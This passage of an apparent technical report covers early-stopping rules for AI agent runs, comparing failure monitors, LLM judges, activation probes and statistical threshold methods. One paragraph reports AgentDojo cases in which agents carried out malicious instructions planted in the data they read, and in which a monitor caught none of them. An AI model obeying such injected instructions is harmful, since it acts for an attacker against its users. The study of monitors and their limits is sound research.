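In general, the rule produces a net gain only if a success is worth less than (*g* − *m*)/*r* times its average compute cost. Here that limit is 3.6 × $5, or $18. Valuing a lost success at its compute cost makes sense when the operator can replace it with another success of the same kind, but not when a customer is waiting for one particular result.

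On the three-hour command-line tasks described earlier, Li and colleagues estimate that compute costs $19 per solved task for Hunyuan hy4 and $838 for GPT-6 Astra. At $838, the stopping rule with the cheaper monitor would save more in compute than it loses in wrongly stopped runs if each success is worth up to about $3,000.

Many operators can't put a dollar value on a success, but they can still ask how much compute each additional success takes, as *Done, But Still Working* (2026) does for coding agents that keep working after their patch passes. With SWE-agent, waiting for each further pass, up to the fourth, raised the share of tasks solved by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points and used 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens per additional solved task. With the simpler mini-SWE-agent, waiting was rarely worthwhile.

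The same approach can help choose a threshold. The activation probes that Ruan and colleagues tested on a crafting game with Qwen-2.5-7B gave these savings:

| Target false-stop rate | Generated tokens saved | Extra saving per extra point of false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31.6% | 10.5 points |
| 5% | 45.0% | 6.7 points |
| 8% | 56.6% | 3.9 points |
| 10% | 60.2% | 1.8 points |

If cost is measured by generated tokens alone, going from 8% to 10% is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than 1.8 times its average compute cost. Going from 3% to 5% is worthwhile when a success is worth up to 6.7 times that cost. The savings varied by 7 to 15 points between repetitions of the experiment, so the last column is only a rough guide.

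### StopLoss

Liang and colleagues built their monitor, also called StopLoss, to keep *m* small. They trained it on 61,315 short windows cut from finished runs by GPT-5.6 models on 4,867 software tasks. Each window contains the step number and the last three actions with their results. They labeled windows from failed runs "abort" and those from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps.

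The monitor consists of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained with a different random seed. Its failure score is the average probability that the copies assign to "abort". The copies don't write out any reasoning, so each check costs only about $0.00024. The monitor checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs by each agent family, aiming for a false-stop rate of 5%.

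They tested two agents, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified and on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where runs were longer. They applied the rule to recordings of complete runs. The last column of the table gives (*g* − *m*)/*r* for their results.

| Agent and benchmark | Change in cost per success | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
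| Luna, Verified | −4.5% | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | 5.5 × its compute cost |
| Sonnet, Verified | +0.2% | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | never |
| Luna, Pro | −24.2% | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | 1.6 × its compute cost |
| Sonnet, Pro | −30.6% | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | 4.3 × its compute cost |

In the first row, the rule kept 99% of the successes. All 425 runs cost only $28.44, or about 9 cents per solved task. The rule saved about $1.55 after monitoring costs but lost three working repairs, so it was worthwhile only if each repair was worth less than about 52 cents.

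On Pro, the same threshold reduced cost per success by 24%, but it stopped 28% of the Luna runs that would have succeeded. These made up more than half of all the runs it stopped. Successful runs typically took 16 steps on Pro instead of 13, so the rule had more chances to stop each one by mistake. The scores of successful runs may also have shifted between the benchmarks.

Two cases suggest what the monitor responds to. It stopped a run on the mathematics library SymPy after 17 steps of inconclusive investigation, which saved $0.225 of the $0.306 cost of a run that did fail. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, it stopped an agent that kept trying to recover a broken terminal session, but that run would have passed.

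The Verified saving could easily disappear. In a larger set of 499 Luna runs, StopLoss correctly stopped only eight failures, and three of them accounted for two-thirds of the avoided cost. Monitoring would cancel the saving if it cost 3.8 times as much. Liang and colleagues also calculate costs at the full price for every input token, although providers charge much less for text a model has already processed. With this discount, the agent's runs would cost less, so monitoring would be a larger share of the total cost and the saving could disappear.

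### General-purpose models as judges

An operator can also ask a general-purpose model to judge the run, which requires no training. Liang and colleagues gave six such models the same windows as StopLoss and asked each for the probability that the run would fail. Each model judged runs by an agent from its own family. The AUC figures compare windows from runs that had already cost similar amounts.

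| Judge | AUC on Verified | Cost per success, Verified | AUC on Pro | Cost per success, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Luna runs* | | | | |
| StopLoss | 0.62 | −4.5% | 0.61 | −24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | +116.8% | 0.66 | +59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.62 | +38.6% | 0.65 | +24.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.60 | +8.4% | 0.64 | 0.0% |
| *Sonnet runs* | | | | |
| StopLoss | 0.56 | +0.2% | 0.58 | −30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | +34.7% | 0.70 | −26.5% |
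| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | +11.6% | 0.61 | −17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | +10.3% | 0.60 | −29.0% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked failures best, but it still lost money on Verified. It stopped 32% of the failing runs and avoided 16.0% of the compute bill, with a false-stop rate of 4.3%. Its checks cost almost 8 cents each and added up to 44.9% of that bill. The formula gives (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) = 1.35, so each success cost 35% more than with no early stopping. With free checks, each success would have cost 12% less. With the same decisions, it would have broken even if the checks had cost about a quarter as much.

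The judges used high reasoning effort, so lower effort or fewer checks might have made them affordable. Whether a judge saves money also depends on how much the agent costs to run. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks of Luna on Verified cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. Sonnet's runs on Pro were expensive enough that all three Claude judges saved at least as much as they cost.

StopLoss had a lower cost per success than every judge in every setting, but it isn't always the better choice. On Sonnet's Pro runs, Opus 5 stopped 33 failures and lost five successes, while StopLoss stopped 21 and lost nine. If a success is worth more than about 1.7 times its compute cost, the four extra successes are worth more than the added cost of using Opus 5.

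A judge also needs access to the evidence that determines whether a run succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a judge based on Mistral-Small-24B, given the complete transcripts of 660 customer-service runs, labelled 97% of the runs as failures, including all 64 successes. Success depended on the final state of a database that the judge could not inspect, and a successful conversation could end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

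### When few runs fail

As the earlier example of 100 runs showed, alarms are less reliable when fewer runs fail. The effect is large for a rule with 30% failure capture and a 5% false-stop rate, used on 1,000 runs:

| Runs that would fail | Correct stops | False stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 25 | 86% |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 40% |

Even the rule in the first row loses money when *V* = $40 and *c* = $3. At those values, stopping pays only if the stopped runs have, on average, less than a 7.5% chance of success. In the first row that chance is 14%, even though 86% of the stops are correct. If the rule still caught the same share of failing runs, it would break even at a false-stop rate of about 2.4% when half of all runs fail, but only about 0.27% when a tenth do.

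Tests often use agents that fail much more than those in everyday use. In the customer-service data from *Structural Baselines*, 87% of the runs in one set failed, and at least 97% of a detector's alarms were correct. That detector caught 63% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 10% of successful ones. At the same rates, only 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

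The same problem affects monitors that interrupt a run without ending it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested one with an AUC of 0.94. It either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On question-answering tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 solved 64% of the time, every version of the intervention cut the success rate by at least 25 percentage points. On household tasks that Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

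In a pilot on the household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed but ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded. An intervention with these rates helps only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it (0.56/(0.12 + 0.56)).

Better agents therefore make futility rules harder to justify on the same tasks, and their remaining failures may also be harder to recognise. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a predictor could distinguish successful from failed runs by the same model on the same task. Across 17 models, stronger models had less predictable failures, with a correlation of −0.66. The AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

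The study also simulated how good a monitor must be to increase the number of tasks solved on a fixed token budget. The simulated operator already concentrated spending on tasks that another model had tended to solve. Stopping runs after five steps then helped only if the monitor reached an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93 within a task. Real monitors, including EarlyEval, reached only 0.50 to 0.55 that early. This supports the suspicion that EarlyEval's good early results come largely from recognising hard tasks.

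Choosing tasks well saved much more than stopping runs. In one test with 2 million tokens, an operator who used the other model's success rates solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for an operator who gave every task an equal turn. That advantage requires earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks. The test also provides little evidence about monitors that wait longer before acting, such as FailFast, whose checks begin after step 20.

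Futility rules may remain useful despite these results. Operators tend to give better agents harder work, which keeps the failure rate up, and longer runs leave more compute to save when a stop is correct.

### Where the balance differs

Wrongly stopping a run does little harm when it is one of many similar attempts, because the search loses only one candidate and can propose others. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that searches for good ways to train language models. Every 15 minutes, another model compares the current training run with the best completed one and decides whether the current run is still likely to beat it. Across four tasks, these checks ended 62% of runs early, which cut GPU use by an estimated 40% to 60%.

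Reinforcement learning also produces many repeated attempts, but each result serves as training data. Gill and colleagues simulated ending such attempts early and using the predicted outcome as the reward. With reference runs collected in advance for each task, this saved 47.5% of the compute, and 84% of the predictions were correct. The other 16% would reward failures or penalise successes, so a wrong stop would distort the training signal and might affect the model's later behaviour.

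If a benchmark records every run stopped by a futility rule as a failure, wrong stops lower the score. Cutting runs short can have a large effect. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of a set of long web tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. A monitor trained on the 100-step runs would learn to treat many runs that would have succeeded with more steps as failures.

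Research problems are the opposite case, because one rare success can justify most of the spending. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open mathematical problems, with up to $300 for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. If every GPT-6 Astra attempt had used its full budget, each solution would have cost about $10,000. If a solution is worth $50,000 and an attempt has $150 left, continuing is worth the money when the chance of success is above 0.3%.

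The base rate is now misleading in the other direction. A rule that stopped attempts at random would be right 97% of the time, because 97% of attempts fail anyway. A rule that stopped 30% of failing attempts and 5% of successful ones, each halfway through its budget, would save about $29,000 for every solution it lost. If the operator spent the savings on equally promising problems, the same total budget would produce about 11% more solutions. But those extra solutions wouldn't help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

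Such a rule is also very hard to test. At a success rate of 3%, an operator would need about 3,400 attempts, costing around $1 million, to collect 100 successful runs for measuring the false-stop rate.

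## Setting a threshold for a run that is checked many times

An operator who accepts a false-stop rate of 5% means 5% of good runs, but a monitor scores each run at every check, and any check can stop a good run by mistake. Suppose a threshold would wrongly stop 2% of good runs at any single check, and each run is checked ten times. If the same runs would exceed the threshold every time, the rule stops 2% of good runs in total. If errors at different checks are independent, a good run passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the rule stops about 18% of good runs. If no good run would exceed the threshold more than once, the rule stops 20%.

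If each of *n* checks has a false-alarm rate of *p*, together they will stop at least *p* and at most *np* of the good runs (Gao, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, 2026). More data on individual checks can't narrow this range, because the total depends on how often different checks raise false alarms on the same run.

Trial statisticians face the same problem when they test accumulating data more than once, so they divide one total error rate among the planned analyses. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system that monitors a stream of AI evaluation results for changes. On streams in which nothing had changed, a standard significance test, repeated on a moving window without such a correction, raised a false alarm in 75% of cases on one dataset and 67% on the other.

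An operator could divide the allowed rate of wrongly stopped runs equally among the checks. If each of ten checks stops at most 0.5% of good runs, the total can't exceed 5%, however the errors overlap. But if the same few runs score badly at every check, the true total is close to 0.5%, and the rule misses failures it could have caught. Setting a 0.5% threshold with 95% confidence also takes almost 600 successful runs.

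### Using each run's highest score

A good run passes every check if its highest failure score stays at or below the threshold. The operator can therefore treat a whole run as one observation:

1. Collect finished, successful runs that the monitor didn't train on and that no stopping rule cut short.
2. Compute the failure score at every check the rule will use, and keep only the highest score from each run.
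3. Sort these maxima and choose a value near the top as the threshold.
4. Stop a new run as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

A run with scores of 0.22, 0.35, 0.71 and 0.40 contributes its maximum, 0.71. If the fifth-highest maximum among 100 successful runs is 0.88, a threshold of 0.88 would have stopped the four runs with higher maximums.

This method needs no assumption about how errors overlap, because a run with high scores at six checks still contributes only one maximum. It also allows for runs of different lengths, provided new runs are about as long as the calibration runs. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, which probably contributed to the jump in StopLoss's false stops on SWE-bench Pro. An operator who starts checking twice as often must recompute the maxima.

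Which of the highest calibration maxima to use as the threshold depends on the guarantee the operator wants. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that controls the false-stop rate on average. A new successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier ones. With 19 calibration runs, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having a higher maximum than all of them, so setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 maxima gives an average false-stop rate of 5%.

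That average includes lucky and unlucky sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the true false-stop rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee, which holds for all but a small share of possible calibration sets. Suppose the threshold is the highest of the maxima from *n* successful calibration runs. It would stop more than 5% of good runs only if all *n* maxima fell in the lower 95% of the distribution. The chance of that is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. The operator therefore needs at least 59 successful runs to be 95% confident that the rule stops no more than 5% of good runs. With fewer, no threshold provides that guarantee, and the rule shouldn't stop any runs.

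| Successful calibration runs | Threshold for 5% on average | Threshold for 5% with 95% confidence | Expected false-stop rate with the confident threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest maximum | none | – |
| 59 | 3rd highest | highest | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10th highest | 5th highest | 2.5% |
| 500 | 25th highest | 17th highest | 3.4% |

With few runs, the confident threshold has to be so strict that it causes only a third of the permitted false stops and catches fewer failures. Collecting more runs allows a lower threshold with the same guarantee.

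The calibration runs also have to be independent. Ten attempts at one task share that task's difficulty, so they provide less information than attempts at ten different tasks. Gao tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations to predict unsafe behaviour, and counted tasks or cases instead of individual attempts. One benchmark of web tasks had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so the monitor raised no alarms.

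In Gao's results on AgentDojo, where the data an agent reads contain planted malicious instructions, one monitor ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.92. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases. The calculations behind a threshold are valid only if the cases used to calibrate it resemble the cases it is later used on.

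A single threshold can also work poorly if scores tend to be higher at some checks than at others. Suppose good runs often score 0.9 at the first check, while the agent is still exploring, but never more than 0.5 after the tenth. Most good runs then have their maximum at the first check, and the threshold is too high to catch a failing run that scores 0.8 later on. Ding and colleagues divide the score at each check by a number fixed in advance, here perhaps 0.9 early and 0.5 late, and take the maximum of the results. The operator must choose these numbers without looking at the calibration runs. A number that is too small at one check inflates the maxima and raises the threshold at every other check.

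### Accumulating evidence with E-valuator

A threshold on individual scores doesn't account for the rest of a run's history, so one bad score after ten good ones has the same effect as an equally bad score after an hour of decline. Sadhuka and colleagues developed E-valuator, a method that combines all the scores so far into one measure of evidence.

The method compares two hypotheses, that the run will succeed and that it will fail. The scores come from a *verifier model*, which in this case means a model that rates each step during the run, not the final test of whether the task was done. At each check *t*, E-valuator computes a likelihood ratio:

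*M*(*t*) = (probability of these scores in a run that fails) / (probability of these scores in a run that succeeds)

The ratio starts at 1. If the scores so far are three times as common among failing runs as among successful ones, it is 3, and a few good scores can lower it again. It is the inverse of the ratio in Wald's test, so high values indicate failure. The method has no second limit for declaring a run successful.

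The rule stops a run when *M* reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-stop rate. For α = 5%, the limit is 20. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality guarantees that at most 5% of successful runs ever reach that limit, however often they are checked.

The reasoning is the same as for Wald's lower limit. Score histories that bring *M* to 20 are at least 20 times as common among failing runs as among successful ones, so at most 5% of successful runs can have such a history.

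Statisticians often explain the ratio as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the run will fail, at odds that would be fair if it were going to succeed. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. An *e-process* is a quantity whose average among successful runs can't exceed 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. The method that *Who Drifted* recommends uses an e-process, and it raised false alarms in only about 3% of the unchanged streams.

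Nobody has the true probabilities, so E-valuator estimates the ratio. For each step it trains a simple classifier, which reads all the scores up to that step and estimates the run's chance of success, *g*. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

*M*(*t*) = (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π)

If 60% of runs succeed, the second factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When the classifier estimates a run's chance of success at 10%, the ratio is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, which is below 20, so the run continues. When the estimate falls to 5%, the ratio is 19 × 1.5 = 28.5, so the rule stops the run. The ratio reaches 20 at an estimate of 7.0%.

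That cut-off depends heavily on the base rate. If 20% of runs succeed, the rule stops a run only when its estimated chance of success falls to 1.2%. If 90% succeed, it stops a run at 31%. Both cut-offs keep the false-stop rate at or below 5%, but stopping a run with an almost one in three chance of success is usually a mistake. In the earlier example, where a success is worth $40 and finishing costs $3, the break-even chance was 7.5%. An operator with a high success rate should therefore also require the estimate to be below the break-even chance before stopping a run.

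### How well the 1/α threshold works in practice

With an exact ratio, the 1/α threshold is usually stricter than necessary. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, work out exactly how much of the allowance goes unused. For a likelihood ratio, their result can be written as

false-stop rate = failure capture / average ratio at which the rule stops good runs

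If the rule stops 40% of failing runs, and the ratio averages 25 when it stops a good one, the false-stop rate is 40%/25 = 1.6%. The rate would be 5% only if the rule stopped every failing run and the ratio was exactly 20 at every stop. In practice, the ratio often jumps past 20, as it did in the example above when it went to 28.5, and many failing runs end before their ratio reaches 20.

If runs have a fixed cap, the operator can use a lower threshold and catch more failures. Ding and colleagues find this threshold by applying the run-maximum method to the ratio itself. De la Peña and colleagues warn that it is valid only up to the planned cap. If the operator extends the cap, the false-stop rate may exceed its limit.

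Errors in the estimated ratio are a more serious problem because they can break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version that used the 1/α threshold directly, with a randomly lowered threshold at the last step, and it exceeded the permitted false-stop rate on four of six datasets. Their main method therefore treats the estimated ratio as an ordinary score and sets the threshold from the highest value it reaches in each run. The method uses half of the calibration runs to train the classifiers and the other half to set the threshold. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the half used to set the threshold.

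The six datasets contain mathematics problems and factual questions. The verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-stop rate of 40%, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | False-stop rate | Failure capture |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Run-maximum threshold on the verifier's own score | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with the 1/α threshold, randomised | 41% | 84% |
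| Stop when the verifier's success estimate is below 40% | 60% | 84% |

E-valuator caught more failures than the other method that stayed within the limit. Part of its lead comes from coming closer to that limit, so the table overstates the benefit of the ratio. Few operators would accept a false-stop rate of 31% anyway.

E-valuator's savings were sometimes small. On the MATH dataset, it used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so the agent kept 86% of its successes. Tokens per success therefore fell by only about 2%, not counting the verifier. On the most favourable dataset, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which reduced tokens per success by about 11%.

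*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions of E-valuator with two plain thresholds on the verifier's score, one that met its limit on average and one that met it with high confidence. The comparison used MATH problems and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.

The version with the 1/α threshold caught the most failures when the permitted rate was low, but with Mistral it exceeded the permitted rates of 5% and 10%. The version with the run-maximum threshold stayed within the permitted rates and caught about as many failures as the confident plain threshold. The plain thresholds raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution.

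This partly contradicts Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a plain threshold caught fewer failures and usually caught them later. The difference may come from the verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues used a newer model trained to grade mathematical reasoning, and its latest score may already contain most of the useful information in the earlier scores. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay only on the failures that a method caught, so a method looks slower if it catches additional failures late in the run.

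The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. At a permitted false-stop rate of 30%, the share of failures caught fell from over 90% to about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the model's own token probabilities.

Most of this evidence comes from short answers to exam-style questions. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested accumulated evidence on longer coding runs. An agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small model, tried to fix the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The researchers used 180 runs to train the monitor and 120 to test it.

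Their monitor is a set of seven readable rules about repeated failed actions, tool errors, editing and testing. With the published settings, a step on which one or more rules fire multiplies the evidence by about 1.07. A step on which no rule fires multiplies it by 0.77, which cancels about four steps on which rules fired. The monitor can stop a run from step 50 onwards, once the evidence reaches 100. If a rule fires at every step, the evidence reaches 100 at step 73.

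On the test runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes. It saved 34% of the tokens, which lowers the tokens used per retained success by about 24%. The false-stop rate was 13.6%, compared with 2.9% on the runs used for learning. With only 22 successful test runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 35%.

Even under ideal conditions, a threshold of 100 guarantees only that at most 11% of successful runs will be stopped by mistake. The threshold accounts for 1%, and the other 10% is Chen and colleagues' allowance for successful runs in which the rules fire unusually often, since the evidence can't be used to limit false stops in those runs.

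### Stopping on a calibrated chance of success

Some monitors estimate a run's chance of success directly, and an operator may prefer to stop a run the first time the estimate falls below a limit ε. If the estimates are correct at the moment of stopping, every stopped run had a chance of success below ε. So if the rule stops a share *s* of all runs, the lost successes amount to less than ε*s* of all runs.

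The threshold doesn't need to be adjusted for the number of checks, because a run can be stopped only once. Suppose the rule stops a run when its chance of success falls below ε = 5%. If it stops 300 of 1,000 runs, it loses fewer than 15 successes on average. If 600 of the 1,000 runs would have succeeded without the rule, the false-stop rate, which is the share of those 600 that the rule stops, is below 2.5% on average. Stochastic curtailment in clinical trials uses the same counting argument.

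Dividing by the base success rate π gives the general form:

false-stop rate < ε*s*/π

When successes are rare, the rule can satisfy this bound and still stop a large share of the runs that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. The monitor estimates both chances correctly. A rule that stops runs with a chance below 1% stops the whole first group, which includes 0.495% of all runs that would have succeeded. Without the rule, 0.995% of all runs would succeed, so the rule loses about half of the successes.

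Stopping those runs could still be right if a success is worth less than 100 times the cost of finishing. The bound on ε ensures that each stop is worthwhile, but an operator who also needs the agent to complete most of the tasks it could complete has to check a false-stop limit as well.

The bound also requires more than ordinary calibration. Suppose 5% of the runs with an estimate of 5% at check 10 go on to succeed, so the monitor is calibrated at that check. Half of these runs have had low estimates for a while, and 1% of them succeed. The other half have just dropped from a much higher estimate, and 9% succeed. A rule with ε just above 5% would have stopped the first half earlier, so the runs it stops at check 10 have a 9% chance of success.

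Random error makes this worse. Suppose each run has a steady 20% chance of success, and the monitor's estimate falls below 5% by chance at 3% of checks. If these errors are independent, ten checks will stop 26% of the runs, and one in five of the stopped runs would have succeeded. With frequent checks, the rule acts on the lowest of many noisy estimates, which is usually too low.

An operator can test for both errors by applying the rule to finished runs that the monitor hasn't seen and counting how many of the runs it would have stopped went on to succeed. If none of 59 such runs succeeded, and the runs are independent, the operator can be 95% confident that runs the rule would stop succeed less than 5% of the time. Thresholds based on the maximum score in each run don't require calibrated probabilities, because the same accidental high scores also raise the maximums of the calibration runs.

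### A separate allowance for each round

*Doomed from the Start*, by Ruan and colleagues, describes a method that gives each check its own threshold. After each of the first six rounds of interaction, a *probe* estimates the chance that the run will fail. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes, at the last token of the agent's action. The run continues only if the estimate stays within the limit for that round, so a successful run has to pass up to six tests in a row. Ruan and colleagues call this a cascade.

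Each round has an allowance, the largest share of successful runs that its test may stop. The method uses successful runs that reached that round to set a threshold that stays within the allowance with 95% confidence. Each allowance can be 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 15%, so six rounds have 46,656 possible combinations. The method simulates all of them on a second set of runs, keeps those whose total false-stop rate is at least two percentage points below the target, and chooses the one that saves the most tokens.

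This resembles beta spending in clinical trials, but trial statisticians choose the schedule in advance and can calculate how errors at different analyses overlap, because they know the test statistic's distribution. The cascade's schedule is fitted to past runs, and the overlap is measured by simulation. Two tests that each stop 2% of good runs can together stop anywhere from 2% to 4%, and the simulation is used to estimate where in that range the combined rate falls.

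Trial statisticians often allow few false stops early on, when the data are still unreliable. The cascade, by contrast, uses its allowance of false stops in the first round if the probe is already accurate, because stopping then saves the most; otherwise it waits. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, a crafting game, the probe had an AUC of 0.86 after one round. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, it started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 in the third round.

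The table shows the share of generated tokens saved at false-stop targets of 10% and 5%.

| Environment and model | Best single check, 10% target | Cascade, 10% target | Cascade, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
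| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Giving every round the same allowance saved at most 8.3%, and nothing on WebShop. The cascade's advantage over a single check was largest where failure became predictable late.

The activations were also more useful than simple signs in the agent's behaviour, such as token probabilities, action length and error messages. At the 5% target, a cascade that used only those signs saved 9.9% of tokens with Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, while one that used the activations saved 41.6%. Combining both brought no further gain. Ruan and colleagues did not test a trained monitor that reads the full text of a run, such as FailFast or StopLoss, which might narrow the gap.

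Choosing the best of 46,656 combinations tends to favour ones that did well on the second set of runs by chance. When the researchers removed the two-point margin and repeated the experiment with 20 different splits of the data, up to 12 of the 20 cascades exceeded their false-stop target on new runs, compared with at most 4 with the margin. The average false-stop rate stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its target in every setting.

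An operator who needs a firm guarantee has to freeze the chosen cascade and test it on fresh runs. If the cascade stops none of *n* successful runs, the operator can be 95% confident that it keeps at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of successes. Certifying that it keeps 98% takes at least 149 successful runs, and certifying 99% takes at least 299. If the agent succeeds half the time, the test needs about 300 runs in total for 98% and 600 for 99%.

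Those are minimums that assume the cascade makes no false stops in the test. A cascade with a true false-stop rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of completing 149 successful runs without a false stop. If the operator allows one false stop in the test, certifying 98% takes 236 successful runs.

The savings may not carry over to the agents most operators use. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and runs lasted at most 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the cascade saved only 10.7% with Qwen-2.5-7B at the 5% target, and the actual false-stop rate was 5.7%. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B produced few successful runs to calibrate on, and the saving fell to 2.4%.

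The percentages also cover only the tokens that the model writes. Those tokens made up about a ninth of the bill in the developer sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. Ruan and colleagues obtained the activations by replaying finished runs and did not measure the overhead of reading them during live runs.

Collecting the calibration data also costs money, unless the operator already has suitable runs. The data for each combination of model and environment in the table came from 800 complete runs. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, a rule that saves 45% of the cost of each run recovers the cost of those 800 after about 1,800 more runs, while a rule that saves 10% takes 8,000.

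## Thresholds fixed in advance and thresholds that adapt

An operator may replace the agent before the threshold has saved enough to cover the cost of its calibration runs. Keeping the threshold then means relying on runs by a different agent, while adjusting it during use makes the false-stop rate harder to know.

### The case for a fixed rule

If the operator writes down the monitor, check times, threshold and cap before any run starts, a program can apply these to thousands of past runs and count how many eventually successful runs the rule would have stopped. That count isn't available when a manager watches each run and decides by feel.

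A fixed rule also helps an operator resist granting one more hour to a run that has already cost a lot. Suppose each further hour costs $3 and has a 5% chance of producing a success worth $40. Each extension then loses only $1 on average, so none looks like a serious mistake. But an operator who grants up to eight of them spends about $20 on average for a 34% chance of success, which is worth about $13. People may also remember the runs that succeeded better than the money lost on the others.

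A false-stop rate also applies only to the procedure tested in the calibration runs. An operator who tightens the threshold after an expensive failure and loosens it after losing a good run is using a different procedure. Drug trials have the same problem. According to the FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the false-positive rate can more than double if investigators change a trial's size in response to interim results and then analyse the trial as if the size had been fixed in advance.

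### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A threshold can fail when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent and the monitor stay the same. Suppose it stops 2% of good runs on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. If 80% of the successful calibration runs were on easy tasks, the overall false-stop rate is 4.6%. If customers then send harder work, and easy tasks make up only 30% of the successes, the rate rises to 11.1%. The change can be larger, as with the StopLoss threshold that stopped 1% of one agent's good runs on one benchmark and 28% on another.

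*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) reports a similar problem with models that reason through a question without using tools. The paper tests an earlier method, Conformal Thinking, which sets its threshold using 50 examples with known answers. When the threshold was calibrated with one model on one collection of competition problems and then used with other models and problems, accuracy for the same number of tokens fell substantially. For strict error limits, 50 examples were often too few to find any valid threshold.

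Recalibrating to a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 successful runs for each combination of model and kind of task. An operator with three models and ten kinds of task would therefore need at least 1,770 successful runs, plus at least 590 for each new model.

### Declaring in advance how the rule may change

Medical statisticians have a compromise called an *adaptive design*. Investigators plan the possible changes before the trial starts, then decide at planned interim analyses whether to make them (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020, *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*).

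One of their examples is a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin to find the dose with a 20% risk of severe side effects. It started at 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and the first apparent severe reaction came at 4,000. From then on, a statistical model re-estimated the risk at each dose as results came in and recommended the dose whose risk was closest to 20%. The trial ended after 37 patients and settled on 5,600. The formula for choosing the dose stayed the same as the dose changed, so when the investigators reclassified that first reaction as less severe, they only had to update the estimates.

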